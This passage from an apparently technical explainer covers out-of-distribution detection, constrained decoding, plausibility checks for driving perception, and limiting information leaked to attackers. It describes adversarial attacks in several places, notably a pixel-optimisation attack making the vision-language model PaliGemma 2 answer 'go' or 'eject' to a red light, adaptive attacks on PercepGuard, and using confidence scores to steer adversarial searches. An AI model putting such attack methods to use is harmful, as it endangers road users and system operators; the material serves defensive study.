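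The gap between the detectors and the classifier with labels varied widely. For a document classifier trained without memos, the Mahalanobis distance detected memos with an AUROC of 0.937, close to the 0.985 of the classifier with labels. For a text classifier trained without posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors reached only 0.51 to 0.60, while the classifier with labels reached 0.882.

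Balachandran also found that one apparent failure came from a mistake in the test. A detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing, because memos were still among the documents that defined what counted as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911. A very low published AUROC may therefore reflect how someone built the test more than how well the detector works.

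### When the model is sure of the wrong label

If a model's features don't distinguish new inputs from in-distribution ones, scores based on logits can't either. These scores also mix up uncertainty about which label fits with uncertainty about whether any label fits. Photographs of several labelled objects, such as the earlier one of a cat and a dog, are in-distribution but still make a model uncertain. Conversely, a model can be confident about a new input that happens to have the features of one known label. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

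They then tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets. The average miss rate at 95% was 66.5% with confidence as the score, and above 60% with the maximum logit, energy or entropy. The largest model, ViT-G/14, did better than most but still missed between 45% and 56% of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score. On pictures of striped textures, all the logit scores did about as badly as guessing.

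The language test used BART, a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of ordinary test pairs. The miss rate was 95.0% to 95.7% for sentence pairs derived from image captions (SNLI) and 82.6% to 88.4% for pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia (QNLI). The SNLI figure is weak evidence of a safety problem, because SNLI uses the same three labels and the model may well have labelled many of the pairs correctly. QNLI is a better example of input that doesn't fit the task, because it pairs questions with sentences.

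Another proposal is to train several networks and reject inputs on which they disagree, or to use a Bayesian method that represents uncertainty about the network's weights. These methods seem promising when training data is scarce, but as the developer collects more pet photos, the plausible networks become more alike and disagree less, even though invoices still arrive. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian detector got worse as they added training data, until it did about as well as an ordinary network.

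### Training on examples of the unknown

Adding a label for "other" seems the most natural repair, and Li and colleagues agree that it removes the mismatch in principle. But in their keyboard and porcupine experiment, it worked only for classes that resembled the examples of "other". They found the same pattern across the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, using the similarity of class names to compare them. The developer of a self-driving car cannot collect a representative sample of surprises, because the car meets a different one each time.

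Outlier exposure, which trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside pictures, has a similar limit and an additional drawback. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. The network trained with outlier exposure was better at detecting most new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs it had trained on. It was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy was more than 10% lower on covariate-shifted pictures of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. The training had made it less confident about unfamiliar-looking pictures, including many it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

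Published tests can hide this dependence on the examples. Many methods use OOD data to tune their settings or combine several scores, and are then tested on the same OOD datasets. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fits such combinations on some OOD datasets and tests them on a held-out one. It concludes that the usual procedure inflates the gain, because the combination is fitted to the direction in which one particular dataset differs from the training data. A developer who tunes a detector on invoices should therefore also test it on something else, such as screenshots.

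### Why a density model is no escape

A density model learns p(x), which is how likely each picture is under the process that produced the training data. Because p(x) doesn't depend on the labels, a developer might hope to avoid the problem by rejecting pictures with low p(x).

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with a model called Glow. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow gave the CIFAR-10 test pictures an average of 3.464 and pictures of house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other types of density model also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the pictures they had been trained on. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10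 pictures a higher likelihood than house numbers.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the error is particularly common when the new data is simpler than the training data. An invoice is mostly blank paper, so it might well get a higher likelihood than a photograph of a cat.

Li and colleagues show that even a perfect density model may rank inputs badly, so defects in the particular models may not fully explain these results. Suppose each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2,1). The table compares two inputs.

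| x | Density under the in-distribution source | Density under the OOD source | Ratio, OOD to in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.39 |

A detector based on p(x) gives −2 and 2 the same score. But if both sources are equally common, the probability that the input is OOD is 0.25% for −2 and 88% for 2. That probability depends on the ratio g(x), which the best rule for refusing also needs. The denominator of g(x) is p(x), but the numerator is the OOD source's density at x, and the training data contains no information about that.

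We can also calculate exact AUROC values for this example. Under the correct model, N(0,1), an input is more unusual the further it is from 0. An OOD value a therefore ranks above an in-distribution value b when a² > b², which means that a − b and a + b have the same sign. These two quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.9214. The AUROC is the probability that both are positive or both are negative, which is 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855.

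If we replace the correct model with N(μ,1) and move μ far to the left, the distance from μ increases with x, so a outranks b whenever a > b, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. This model describes the training data very badly, and it is a better detector only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they came from N(−2,1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model would still get 0.855.

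Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network, then made the model cruder in steps. Each step worsened its fit to the ordinary data, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

The level of detail a model records also affects which inputs it treats as unusual. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is about 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that records breeds will treat nearly every dog as unusual. Recording only "dog" and "cat" would avoid this, but choosing that level of detail requires knowing what should count as unusual.

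Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a fix in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The most likely single point can almost never occur. For example, the most likely list of 10,000 independent draws from N(0,1) is all zeros, yet the length of a real list, as a vector, is almost always close to 100. Their test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and it detected the OOD data in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

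Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on what one measures. The list of zeros has an extremely unusual Euclidean length but a typical average of 0. A list of 10,000 ones has the typical length of 100 but a very unusual average. The typicality test improves on raw likelihood, but someone still has to choose the measurement without having seen the OOD inputs.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

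In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any method trained only on in-distribution examples could be sure to succeed given enough of them. They count the task as learnable if the method's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as the number of examples grows, for every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution sources under consideration.

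A simplified case shows why this is unrealistic. Suppose 10% of a pet service's photos show huskies, and half of all its inputs are OOD. In one town the OOD inputs are all invoices, while in another they are all photos of wolves that nobody could tell from the huskies. The training photos are the same in both towns, so any method produces the same detector for both.

| What the detector does with husky-like pictures | Errors in the invoice town | Errors in the wolf town |
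|---|---|---|
| Accept them | 0% | 50% |
| Reject them | 5% | 5% |

The table is for a detector that gets everything else right. The best choice is to accept in the invoice town and reject in the wolf town, but the developer could not learn from a million more pet photos which town the service is in.

The extended version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection is not learnable if all pairs of sources are possible, because some of them overlap in this way. Detection can also be unlearnable when the two sources never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, for instance, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photos of a fixed size meet that condition, but with 256^150,528 possible pictures, a guarantee that holds only as training data grows without limit has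 little practical value.

The theorems rule out a single method that is guaranteed to approach the best result whatever arrives, but they don't imply that every detector must be bad. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, including for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data required may differ from case to case, which turns several negative results positive. The relaxed definition wouldn't help with the huskies, where the obstacle is a lack of information about the wolves.

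### How far broad training has helped

Networks pretrained on a large, varied set of images learn more distinctions than their final labels require, which weakens the first step of the argument. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used such pretraining to raise the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 model from 85% to 96%. With one example image from each OOD class, the AUROC reached 98.7%.

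Li and colleagues accept that training on a large, broad collection helps, but they point out that the collection may already contain the "unknown" classes. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, which developers often use for pretraining, and detection improved abruptly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Even for ViT-G/14, which was trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier with access to OOD examples fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD.

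Current models do much better on the older tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates of 16.9% on the NINCO dataset and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD for EVA02-L, a strong classifier. Those rates come from the best of 21 detectors for each dataset, which an operator could not pick in advance, and EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21K.

They then built a harder test from ImageNet's own mistakes. Human annotators checked 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 labels, and confirmed that 655 show something outside those labels, such as a fish called a Denison barb that had been labelled "electric ray". On these pictures, the best pairing of eight classifiers and the 21 detectors had a miss rate of 64.4%. The rate for ordinary stray inputs is probably lower, because these pictures had already fooled the people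 who first labelled ImageNet, but the result shows that near-OOD detection remains unsolved for current models.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested image-text models with negative names. The table gives the miss rate of the best model, SigLIP2-g, with different sources of names.

| Negative names | Miss rate at 95% |
|---|---|
| None (best logit score) | 71.8% |
| A general dictionary | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each label, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
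| The correct names of the unknown objects | 6.0% |

The model could recognise nearly all the unknown objects once someone had supplied their names. The hard part is guessing the right names beforehand, which is the same problem as choosing examples for an "other" label.

### When stray inputs are rare

AUROC and the miss rate do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of a detector's rejections that are correct does. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 60%. The detector catches 400 of the OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 49,950 of the 999,000 ordinary ones. Only 400 of its 50,350 rejections, or 0.8%, are correct.

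| OOD inputs per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 200,000 | 25,000 | 89% |

Catching more OOD inputs would not change the first row much. If the detector caught all 1,000 with the same false alarm rate, 2% of its rejections would be correct. If it still caught 400, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04% for half of its rejections to be correct, and a threshold that strict would catch fewer than 400.

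At the veterinary practice's prices, checking 50,350 photos would cost €100,700, and catching 400 invoices would save €8,000. The detector would still break even if about 9% of the ordinary photos it wrongly rejected were ones the model would have mislabelled.

The task is easier when the deployment conditions are known. In aviation, engineers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a check against this domain tests whether an input is a plausible member of the operating environment. The veterinary practice could do something similar by accepting only pictures from a fixed camera above its examination table. It would then receive almost no pictures of invoices, and the remaining unexpected inputs, such as rabbits and an empty table,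 would be few enough to collect as examples of "other". Developers don't have this control over pictures uploaded through a public page.

### Catching errors instead of strangers

Guérin and colleagues prefer out-of-model-scope detection, which aims to stop the model's wrong answers. To show how this differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD input and accepts every ordinary one. In 18 experiments with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also mislabels some ordinary pictures. It missed more in the experiments with covariate shift and adversarial examples.

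An OOD detector misses a much larger share of errors when the test contains few OOD inputs. If the model is right on 98% of the 999,000 ordinary inputs in the earlier example, it makes 19,980 errors on those and 1,000 on the OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would then stop fewer than 5% of all errors.

The two aims also lead to different choices of detector. Guérin and colleagues compared six methods on 27 datasets with two networks. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at catching OOD inputs. When they left misclassified training pictures out of the boxes, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were right stayed at 68%.

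A developer can measure error detection with any labelled sample, without deciding what counts as OOD. Dario and colleagues describe the aim as rejecting inputs on which the model is not acceptably accurate, a definition that also covers models that predict a number. But an error detector still has to recognise invoices using the same features and logits as before.

Detectors can also perform poorly on ordinary errors. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector without access to OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Using the detectors' scores to decide which predictions to withhold achieved, on average, between 14% and 37% of the improvement over random refusal that a perfect ranking of the errors would have given.

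## Restricting answers to allowed and plausible ones

A system that fails to detect a bad input may still detect a bad answer. It can check whether the answer is on the list of allowed answers and whether it is plausible in the circumstances. For the veterinary practice's classifier, "cat" is always an allowed answer, but it is implausible if the appointment was booked for a dog.

The cat/dog model always passes the test for allowed answers because it can return only those two labels. But developers now also use language models as classifiers, and vision-language models, which accept pictures along with text. They put the question and the labels in a prompt and read the answer from the text the model generates. The model can use any of the many thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so its answer may not be one of the labels.

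### A red light that means "go"

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (January 2026) describes an experiment with PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. When given a picture of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go, the model answered "stop".

The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model and knew the prompt, but could change only the picture. A program repeatedly calculated which pixel changes would raise the logit of "go" relative to that of "stop", and made a small change in that direction. After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 it led by 13.7 to 5.6. If these were the only two labels, softmax would give "go" a confidence of 0.9997 after 20 steps, so a confidence threshold would not help.

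When the program's target was "eject" instead, the model answered "eject". NVIDIA points out that the application's designers may not have considered this output. The model could return it because, unlike a classifier with two labels, it in effect has as many classes as tokens. Depending on its design, the program that receives the word might ignore it, crash, or treat anything other than "stop" as permission to drive.

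NVIDIA also tried confining the changes to a white square, like a sticker on the scene. This worked only with nearly pixel-perfect placement, so it would probably fail on a real street. An attacker who controls a banner advertisement in a screenshot would find exact placement easier.

### Matching the answer against a list

The simplest protection is to compare the generated text with the list of labels and reject any text that isn't on it. This would stop "eject", and the operator could also take the rejected word as a sign that something is wrong with the picture or the prompt.

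Exact matching also refuses correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "Stop." with a full stop. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, measured a similar effect on mathematical word problems. They extracted answers both by searching for the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a number and by using a second language model. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the strict pattern found a correct answer to 25.8% of the problems, and the second model found one to 69.3%. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 82.5% and 86.0%. Changing the model can therefore greatly change a matching rule's false alarm rate, even if the new model is just as accurate.

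A developer can reduce these errors by ignoring capitalization and punctuation and by listing acceptable synonyms. Searching for a label inside a longer answer is riskier, since "do not stop" contains "stop". A second language model can interpret such answers better. In a test by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 293 of 300 responses. But the second model can also return any text, so the system must still check its output.

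### Masking everything outside the list

Constrained decoding prevents the model from generating a forbidden answer at all. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of tools for this purpose, describes it as masking, at each step, the tokens that do not fit the constraint. The software sets their probabilities to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum. For one-token labels, the new probability of an allowed label s is

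P(s) / Z

where P(s) is its original probability and Z is the probability mass on allowed labels, meaning the sum of P over all of them. The table shows two invented pictures.

| Picture | "stop" | "go" | "eject" | Other tokens | Z | "go" after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.900 | 0.097 | 0.003 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.960 | 0.67 |

For picture A, the model almost certainly generates something other than "stop" or "go", which exact matching would reject. With masking, the system returns "go" with a probability of 0.67, the same as for picture B. Masking therefore forces a choice between the labels again, as a closed label set does, because dividing by Z removes the evidence that neither label suited the picture.

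The system should therefore log Z before masking and return no answer when Z is too low. A developer can set the threshold from the values of Z on ordinary pictures, as for an out-of-distribution detector.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt stays the same and the correct answer is in the allowed set. This is because masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a number no greater than 1, so that probability stays the same or rises. If "stop" is correct for picture A and the model samples its answer, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 33%.

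Under this measure of accuracy, a refusal is no better than a wrong label. Suppose instead that the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a refusal, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. The expected penalty for picture A is then 0.002 + 0.997 × 0.1, or about 0.10, without masking and 0.67 with it. Masking makes a correct answer over 300 times more likely but also raises the expected penalty more than sixfold. The theorem does not apply to an invoice sent with a cat/dog prompt, since neither allowed answer is correct.

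Masking one token at a time causes another problem when labels have several tokens, because it can favour a less likely label. Suppose the allowed answers are "stop", with a probability of 0.2, and "go ahead". The model starts with "go" with a probability of 0.3 but continues with "ahead" only 1% of the time, so the whole label has a probability of 0.003. Masking raises the probability of "go" to 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, and then permits only "ahead". The software therefore selects "go ahead", although "stop" was originally about 67 times more likely. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work which found that simple constrained decoding can shift a model towards answers with valid form but worse content, and this is one way that can happen. For a short list, the developer can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of complete labels. The probability mass to log is then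 their sum, 0.203.

### Low mass on an ordinary input

Z can be low for an ordinary input if the model spreads probability over synonyms of the allowed labels. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, where different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. Suppose the allowed labels are "go" and "stop", and the model gives "halt" 0.45, "go" 0.30 and "stop" 0.20 for a red light. Masking returns "go" at 0.60, even though "stop" and "halt" together have 0.65. Counting synonyms towards their label would fix this case. Holtzman and colleagues instead propose reweighing each option by how likely it already is in that kind of task.

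According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), synonyms cannot change the answer if the probability mass outside the label set is smaller than the gap between the two most likely labels. Even if all the outside mass belonged to the runner-up, the top label would still win. Picture B meets this condition, with 0.04 outside and a gap of 0.32, but the "halt" example has 0.50 outside and a gap of only 0.10. A cautious developer could refuse every answer that fails the condition, without having to tune a threshold. However, as the paper's title indicates, high mass on the labels does not guarantee a correct answer.

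The prompt also strongly affects the mass. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews and to return exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". The prompt stayed the same, but the mask allowed these two words in one condition and only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", in another.

| Condition | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
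| No mask | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Mask allows the labels | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Mask allows only alternatives | 76.0% | 83.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Masking to the requested labels made almost no difference, presumably because the models already followed the instruction to use them. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the mask and the prompt used different words, so both should use the same ones. But a model that follows such an instruction may also put nearly all its probability on "cat" and "dog" when it receives an invoice. Z would then be high, and the check would miss the invoice. A developer should measure Z on some inputs that fit none of the labels before relying on it.

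### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Forcing a model to answer in a set format can also change its accuracy. Tam and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found that accuracy fell on reasoning tasks but often rose on classification. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diseases, its accuracy was 41.6% in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode, which forces the output into a standard data format. But when LLaMA 3 8B sorted financial texts into five categories, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.8% with a required format.

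Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps classification by restricting the possible answers, although the mode they describe guarantees only valid JSON, not that the answer will be a disease from the list. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several names, its score fell from 56.7% in free text to 1.8% in JSON mode. They traced this drop to the order of the JSON responses, which all gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help.

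Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue that most such losses come from differences in the prompt and required format. When they kept both the same, masking matched or improved the accuracy of their open models on reasoning tasks. Requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised one model's score on the name task by 17.4 percentage points. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), some of the same researchers let the model reason freely and constrained only its final answer. Qwen3-1.7B then scored 69.7% on the name task, compared with 45.4% when the constraint covered the whole output.

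It seems sensible to let a classifier reason freely where the task needs it and to apply the mask only to the label. Masking still forces the classifier to choose one of the allowed labels, which is a stronger objection to it than any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Offering "none of these"

A developer can add "none of these" to the prompt. The mask must then allow this answer too, or the model can never return it. Adding the option takes little work, but models often fail to return it when they should.

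*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions. The instructions stated that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one would lose a point. The models still chose an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Even on questions that a model had reliably answered correctly when the right option was present, the rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 12.8% for GPT-5-mini and 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano.

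How hard it is for a model to recognize that no option fits depends on how similar the wrong options are to the truth. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested two vision-language models on pictures of animals. When the wrong options for dog pictures came from unrelated subjects, both models chose "None of the above" almost every time, but they struggled in harder cases. By analogy, if the options are "cat", "dog" and "none of these", an invoice is probably an easy case and a fox a harder one.

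Models can also choose the new option when a correct answer is available. In the same work, adding it to such questions lowered InternVL 2.5-8B's accuracy on bird species from 61.4% to 55.7%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a larger effect on true/false logic questions, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average and models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same option made little difference on multiple-choice questions. Relabelling the true/false answers as A, B and C did not remove the effect for most models, so letter labels were not the main cause of the difference between the two formats.

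These results come from different models and questions, so they do not give an error rate for a new application. To measure that rate, a developer would need a sample of ordinary inputs that should get a label and a sample of inputs that should not.

### Whether the answer is believable

A plausibility check tests whether an allowed answer is consistent with other knowledge. Most of the examples below concern driving, where a system has several sensors and detects the same object many times. Each check has exceptions that arise in ordinary situations.

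| Check | Answer it would question | Ordinary event that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over time | A stop sign becomes a speed limit sign | A passing lorry hides one sign and reveals another |
| Behaviour against label | A "person" keeps pace with a car at 40 mph | A person rides on the back of a truck |
| Scene context | A stop sign moves along in the car's own lane | A truck carries road signs to a building site |
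| Physical limits | A car appears ahead without having approached | A car pulls out from behind a van |
| Second sensor | The camera shows an obstacle but the other sensor measures open road | Rain disturbs one of the sensors |

A developer can write some of these checks as short programs. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) proposes functions that examine a model's inputs and outputs and report possible errors, for example when the predicted class of an object in a video changes rapidly. These functions can find high-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would miss. The paper also uses some of them to generate approximate labels for the inputs they flag, and training on these labels improved model quality by up to 46% in relative terms.

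*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a car that correctly identified a stop sign in three frames and began to brake. From the fourth frame, an attacker changed the label to "speed limit sign". HUDSON, a system that uses a language model to reason about recent frames, detected the change and slowed the car for a possible stop sign. It also flagged a vehicle in front whose label had changed to "stop sign".

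Other systems learn or predict what consistent data should look like. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments, since an attack may disturb the agreement between them. LiDAR measures distance with laser light, and an attacker can fake the reflections it detects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses objects' earlier motion to predict where they should be. Its prototype detected fake cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%.

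A second sensor can be wrong too. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes errors in stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two nearby viewpoints. Repeated patterns cause errors in matching the two pictures. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto a vehicle, part of it seemed close enough to trigger braking. A striped fence can cause similar errors without an attacker. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, so agreement between two stereo systems would be weak evidence that they are right. A sensor that works on a different principle should provide a better check.

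### PercepGuard: does the person move like a car?

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a check called PercepGuard against attacks that change an object's label. In their main example, an attacker puts a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind it detects a person and brakes. PercepGuard works in four steps:

1. An object detector labels each object and draws a box around it. A tracker links the boxes of the same object across frames.
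2. PercepGuard receives only the boxes, each described by the position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network updates its summary of the object's movement with each new box.
3. The network predicts a class from this summary. Cars usually have wide boxes and often stay near the centre of the picture, while pedestrians have narrow boxes and drift towards the side as the vehicle passes them.
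4. If the predicted class differs from the detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

For the road test, Man and colleagues selected bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. They used 1,400 videos for training and 200 for testing. With no attack, PercepGuard disagreed with the correct label for 5% of objects, compared with a false alarm rate of 8% on simulated videos. At the 5% rate, 64% of scenes with 20 objects would have at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

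Five frames were enough for a decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the test videos have only five frames per second, so the boxes covered most of a second of movement. A faster camera might need more than five frames to show the same movement.

An adaptive attacker knows about PercepGuard and searches for a picture that changes both the label and the boxes. For example, making a car's box tall instead of wide helps the car pass as a person. The table gives PercepGuard's detection rate among the objects the attacker managed to mislabel. The patches in the first two rows measure 60 × 60 pixels, about 2% of the image, enough to cover the back of most cars in the videos. In the simulation, PercepGuard also received its own vehicle's speed and the other object's relative speed.

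| Attack | Data | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of the check | Road videos | 100% |
| Patch, adaptive attacker | Road videos | 85.7% |
| Over half of the picture, adaptive attacker | Road videos | 42.4% |
| Patch, adaptive attacker | Simulation with speeds | 99.4% |
| Patch and false LiDAR data, adaptive | Simulation with speeds | 97.9% |
| Patch and false speed-sensor data, adaptive | Simulation with speeds | 85.3% |
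| Patch and both kinds of false data, adaptive | Simulation with speeds | 72.7% |

Man and colleagues credit the speed data with the improvement from 85.7% to 99.4%. This is plausible, because a person cannot keep pace with a fast car, and the attacker cannot change the vehicle's own speed by altering a picture. However, the two figures come from different datasets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the speed data. The lower rates show that the extra evidence helps less if the attacker can falsify it too. Controlling the camera, LiDAR and speed sensor together would be difficult, since the attacker would have to synchronise all three attacks.

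In trials with real vehicles, a screen or a projector displayed the attack pictures, and PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. Adaptive attacks changed the label in only 45.5% of cases with the screen and 20% with the projector, and PercepGuard caught all the successful ones. Better equipment might raise these rates, and Man and colleagues estimate that a screen large enough for the 60 × 60 patch could cost $40,000.

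*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by another team, reports a less favourable result for PercepGuard, an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences that the team built. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of ordinary and attacked objects, a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% would give an F1 of about 0.97. This result is not decisive either, because the team had a competing defence, which scored 0.812 to 0.834, and described the test sequences as hard to construct.

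Later systems add more kinds of evidence. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that adaptive attacks on their system need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. Yu, Li and colleagues combine several forms of consistency reasoning in *PhySense* to detect wrong labels. An attacker must satisfy more conditions when a system checks more evidence, but the system can also flag more ordinary objects by mistake.

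### Wrong answers that pass and true ones that fail

If a classifier misreads a red traffic light as green, its answer, "go", is allowed and often plausible. A check on agreement over time has to accept a change from red to green, because lights do change that way. Checking the light's position and size doesn't help either, since they are the same whichever colour is lit. To catch the error, the system needs other evidence of the colour, such as cross traffic that is still moving or a radio signal from the light. At an empty junction without such a signal, the wrong answer would pass.

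The veterinary practice has a similar problem. It can compare each label with the species in the appointment book, which would catch a dog labelled "cat". But if the classifier labels stray invoices "cat" and "dog" equally often, about half of those labels will match the booking by chance. The check would also flag a correct label when an owner brings the cat to the dog's appointment.

Rare events are a more serious problem on the road. Suppose that among a million objects labelled "person", ten are real people moving in ways the training videos never showed, and one is a car that an attack has caused to be mislabelled. If the check flags nine of these people and the car, nine of the ten alarms are for real people. A system that ignored every object the check flagged would fail to brake for someone running across a motorway.

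Man and colleagues therefore recommend that the check report an anomaly to the vehicle's planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object. The planner still has to choose a response. Slowing down for a doubtful stop sign usually does little harm, but an attacker who displays an image of a person on the back of a truck may want the vehicle behind to brake, and a planner that slows the vehicle as a precaution would partly produce that result.

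## Limiting what an answer reveals to an attacker

Even an allowed, plausible and correct answer can help an attacker, who can compare it with the answers to other queries. Attackers may use these answers to copy the model, find out whose data was used to train it, or search for adversarial examples. Operators can make these attacks harder by returning less information or answering fewer queries, but a measure that works against one attack may do little against another.

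### How much a score gives away

With two labels, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so anyone who sees the confidence p can recover the gap:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the cat/dog service labels a photo "cat" with a confidence of 0.9731. The gap is ln(0.9731 / 0.0269), or 3.59. The table shows what an attacker learns if the service returns less information.

| Answer | Gap between the logits |
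|---|---|
| "cat", 0.9731 | 3.59 |
| "cat", 0.97 | Between 3.32 and 3.66 |
| "cat", 1.0 | At least 2.94 |
| "cat" | Above 0 |

Suppose the attacker slightly changes the photo and the confidence falls to 0.9725. The gap narrows by about 0.02 to 3.57, so the model has moved towards "dog" and the attacker keeps the change. If the service rounds to two decimals, both photos get 0.97 and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped.

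An attacker who gets only labels can still look for the decision boundary, where the logits are equal and the label changes. The next table lists the usual measures and their effect on each kind of attack.

| Measure | Copying the model | Inference about training data | Search for adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Makes each answer less exact | Hides small differences in confidence | Hides the effect of small changes |
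| Scores for the top labels only | Gives less information per query | Hides the scores of unlikely labels | Has little effect if the target label stays on the list |
| Label only | Forces a search for the boundary | Still shows errors and, after many queries, distance from the boundary | Forces a search along the boundary |
| Added noise | Forces more queries | Can mislead attacks that use scores | Forces more queries |
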